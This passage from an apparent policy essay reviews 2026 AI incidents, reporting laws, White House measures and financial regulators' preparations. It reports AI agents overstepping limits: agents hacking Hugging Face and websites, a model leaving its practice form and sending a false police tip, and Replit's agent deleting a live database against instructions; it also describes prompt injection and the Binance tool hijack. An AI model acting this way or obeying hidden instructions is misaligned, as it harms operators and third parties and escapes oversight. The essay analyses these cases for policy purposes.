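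The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the theft was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is mainly a reason for companies to limit what their own AI tools can reach. People deceived Binance's staff and then its software, and a ban on hackers' use of AI would have addressed neither deception.

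Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, but Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

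AI was indirectly connected to the security agency's outage. It had been finding security flaws in software faster than before, organizations were racing to patch them, and a hurried patch can break a working system. The director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the outage. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had warned of the same danger in June in her speech *Agents of change* (2026), citing a faulty security update from the company CrowdStrike that disrupted computers in 2024. Perrow predicted this pattern, in which a safeguard contributes to a later failure. The outage also makes AI failures harder to count, because the AI had worked as intended.

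### Laws written for worse accidents

Lawmakers in Europe and two American states had passed reporting laws before the disclosures of July 2026. The federal measures came afterwards.

| Measure | When officials wrote it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's reporting duty | Adopted in 2024 | In force, first investigation open |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | In force |
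| New York's RAISE Act | Passed in 2025 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Not passed |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary, first deadline on 31 December |
| White House reporting demand | October 2026 | No stated penalty |
| Federal practices for AI incidents | October 2026 | Voluntary |

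California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours after discovery if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, shorten the usual limit to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the hacks so far has clearly met that definition. Under California's law, for example, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the hacks caused no deaths or injuries.

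The EU's law has a similar problem. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. OpenAI reported that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the law defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the hack caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. So the first enforcement case under the law may be about a report that OpenAI had no legal duty to make.

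A rule written before a disaster is useful only if it fits the disaster, as the market access rule fitted Knight's. Lawmakers wrote the AI laws with catastrophes in mind, but the first failures were trespasses. A regulator that receives reports only of deaths will also miss the minor incidents that Vaughan considered most informative.

In Philadelphia, better monitoring would have saved more time than a shorter reporting deadline. A deadline normally starts when the company discovers the incident, so even a 24-hour limit would have removed only the last week or two of the 81 days.

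It is also unclear who is legally responsible. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. By contrast, Knight had to pay for its router's trades regardless of intent, because the trades were legally its own.

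### A demand without a stated penalty

The White House responded to Anthropic's October report the day it came out. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement didn't say how the government would enforce this or punish a company that stayed silent. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

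Anthropic rated the October cases as significantly less severe than those it reported in July and September, yet they drew a stronger response. This is only weak evidence against the expectation that attention fades. Some of the websites belonged to the government, which probably affected the response more than the size of the harm did. The incidents also came within months of each other, whereas the flash events in bonds, sterling and the yen were about two years apart. Downs's cycle allows for a period of alarm before interest drops.

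About a week later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. Guidance this detailed normally takes longer than a week to write, so the agencies had probably started before Anthropic's report, much as the SEC had started on its audit trail before the flash crash.

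The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In a cybersecurity incident, the computer system is the target. The visa applications look like a control incident, since the model left the practice form it was supposed to use. The Binance theft probably wasn't one, because the definition excludes cases where an attacker directs the AI.

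The false tip is harder to classify. Sending it was a serious mistake, but Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on webpages and had not forbidden it to use forms. If a failure counts as an incident only when the model breaks a set limit, a company that sets vague limits will have fewer incidents to report.

The guidance also covers near misses, which none of the trading rules described earlier did systematically. It recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, work out the cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. Clearfield and colleagues wanted something similar for trading firms. But Hoefer points out that an honest account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another company trying to avoid the same accident.

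The government has sent mixed signals about that risk. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, says the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told companies on 3 December that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct. A company's lawyers may well advise it to say as little as possible until an agency puts any protection in writing.

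### Auditors, self-regulation and a proposed ban

The White House accord came ten days before Anthropic's report. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, promised several layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for setting out what the auditors should check.

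Outside auditors could still notice missing controls, which Knight's own compliance staff failed to do. But Knight later hired its consultant under an SEC order, whereas the accord is voluntary, so it does not yet count as lasting regulation, however well it works.

The administration may also let the industry write and police its own standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, could permit a self-regulatory organization for AI safety and security. American brokers already have a self-regulatory organization, FINRA. It works partly because brokers who deal with the public have to join, it can fine them, and the SEC supervises it. An AI organization without these features would be closer to the voluntary code that followed the sterling crash.

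Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Reason reported that in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even Ted Kaufman, the angriest senator after the flash crash, never asked for anything comparable.

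This is a stronger sign of backlash than the trading failures produced in Congress, and Smalley also describes public and Republican discontent with the administration's light touch. But the bill has not passed, and it mainly reflects its sponsors' worry about systems more capable than people, rather than the incidents of 2026. A fake police tip is weak evidence for or against that worry.

None of this tests the expectation about permits, because OpenAI and Anthropic need no permit to release a model.

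### How financial regulators are preparing

Financial regulators have spent more time on failures that might happen. The SEC's main proposal on the subject, made in July 2023 under Gary Gensler, was about fairness. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers what investors do. An app that encouraged customers to trade more often because the broker earned more when they did would have been an obvious target. Firms objected that the proposal's definition of such software was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet.

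The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with its proposed extension of Regulation SCI. The withdrawal reflected new leadership and is weak evidence of how the agency would respond to a crash. The rule would have done little to prevent one.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for stress tests built around AI. In a speech five months later, Breeden defended the Bank's record and cited a letter to the committee describing the Bank's work, which included surveys of AI use going back to 2019. Surveys don't fully address the committee's complaint about inaction, but Breeden also described some steps beyond them.

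The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents make them herd. Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, and the Bank has not proposed a rule.

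Circuit breakers already stop everyone from trading when prices fall far enough, whether people or AI agents are selling. A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to recognize their orders, perhaps with tags like those India now requires for algorithms. It could also make a crash worse. If buyers were bidding for 2,000 shares close to the current price and AI agents had placed the bids for 1,500 of them, switching off the agents to stop their selling would also remove three-quarters of that demand. A switch that blocked only new sell orders would avoid this, but agents might rush to sell before it was triggered, which is known as the magnet effect.

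Regulators may have some time to work this out. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing a review by an industry standards body. Consumers mostly ask AI agents for recommendations and then buy things themselves. She added that both could change quickly. The evidence is limited, because the review reflects practitioners' own view of their work and brokers have begun to let ordinary customers connect agents to their accounts.

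By November the Bank of England was more worried about AI agents in general. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The report's summary connects this mainly to cyberattacks and breakdowns, and to the growing number of financial firms that depend on the same technology and suppliers. This is close to Gensler's fear of firms sharing a few models, but the shared weakness could be a security flaw as easily as a trading strategy.

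### Failures that incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database is one place to start when estimating how often AI fails in trading. Its editors compile this public collection largely from news reports, and it includes the widely reported 2010 flash crash. Smaller trading failures usually reach regulators first and often don't become public.

The regulator's account of Citigroup's May 2021 router fault appeared three years later, and only because a different accident had led to a fine. US exchanges must report serious faults to the SEC under Regulation SCI, but those reports are confidential. Even after a fault becomes public, an editor has to decide whether it involved AI. Many people would say Citigroup's fault did not, because the router followed fixed rules.

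Firms are more likely to describe a weakness fully if rivals and hackers won't read about it, but confidentiality also makes comparisons between industries misleading. A chatbot's insult to a customer is recorded because the customer can post a screenshot, while a trading agent's $5 million loss may leave no public trace. Regulators could fix much of this problem by publishing yearly counts of faults, with rough sizes and causes but without firms' names. The new federal channels for AI incidents will leave the same gap in the public record if all reports stay confidential.

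### Are AI developers getting used to the warnings?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that a language model's output is inherently unreliable, so other software should check it before anything important happens. Companies increasingly skip that check and let agents act directly. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax further, and each temporary shortcut becomes normal practice.

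Rehberger's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or email and an agent obeys them. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks, but companies still release vulnerable agents with a warning that the agent might compromise the user's computer. Rehberger thinks developers have mistaken the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison (2025), a programmer who shares this concern, asked whether anyone would care before an attack caused a loss large enough to make headlines. The hijacked tool at Binance may be the first such case, although the thieves also used older methods.

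The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published before Rehberger's essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. On this view, mistakes by early agents are to be expected from a young technology, and companies will learn to contain them because failures are expensive.

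There is some evidence for each side. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit apologized and separated test databases from live ones, which protects against many kinds of mistake. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs because a competitor had an accident, a prompt that NASA's engineers didn't have. The search suggests that Anthropic had not stopped noticing warnings.

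But both companies had given agents access to live systems before they had reliable ways to limit or monitor what the agents did. That is the behaviour Rehberger describes, even if a company apologises afterwards. His argument that accepted standards slipped is weaker, because the industry, like the currency markets, had few standards to begin with.

Anthropic has set itself such a standard by promising to keep live internet access off in its internal evaluations until its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism will look better founded if Anthropic restores access because the monitoring has passed a demanding test, but restoring it because the tests have become inconvenient and nothing bad has happened for a while would be an example of what Rehberger describes.
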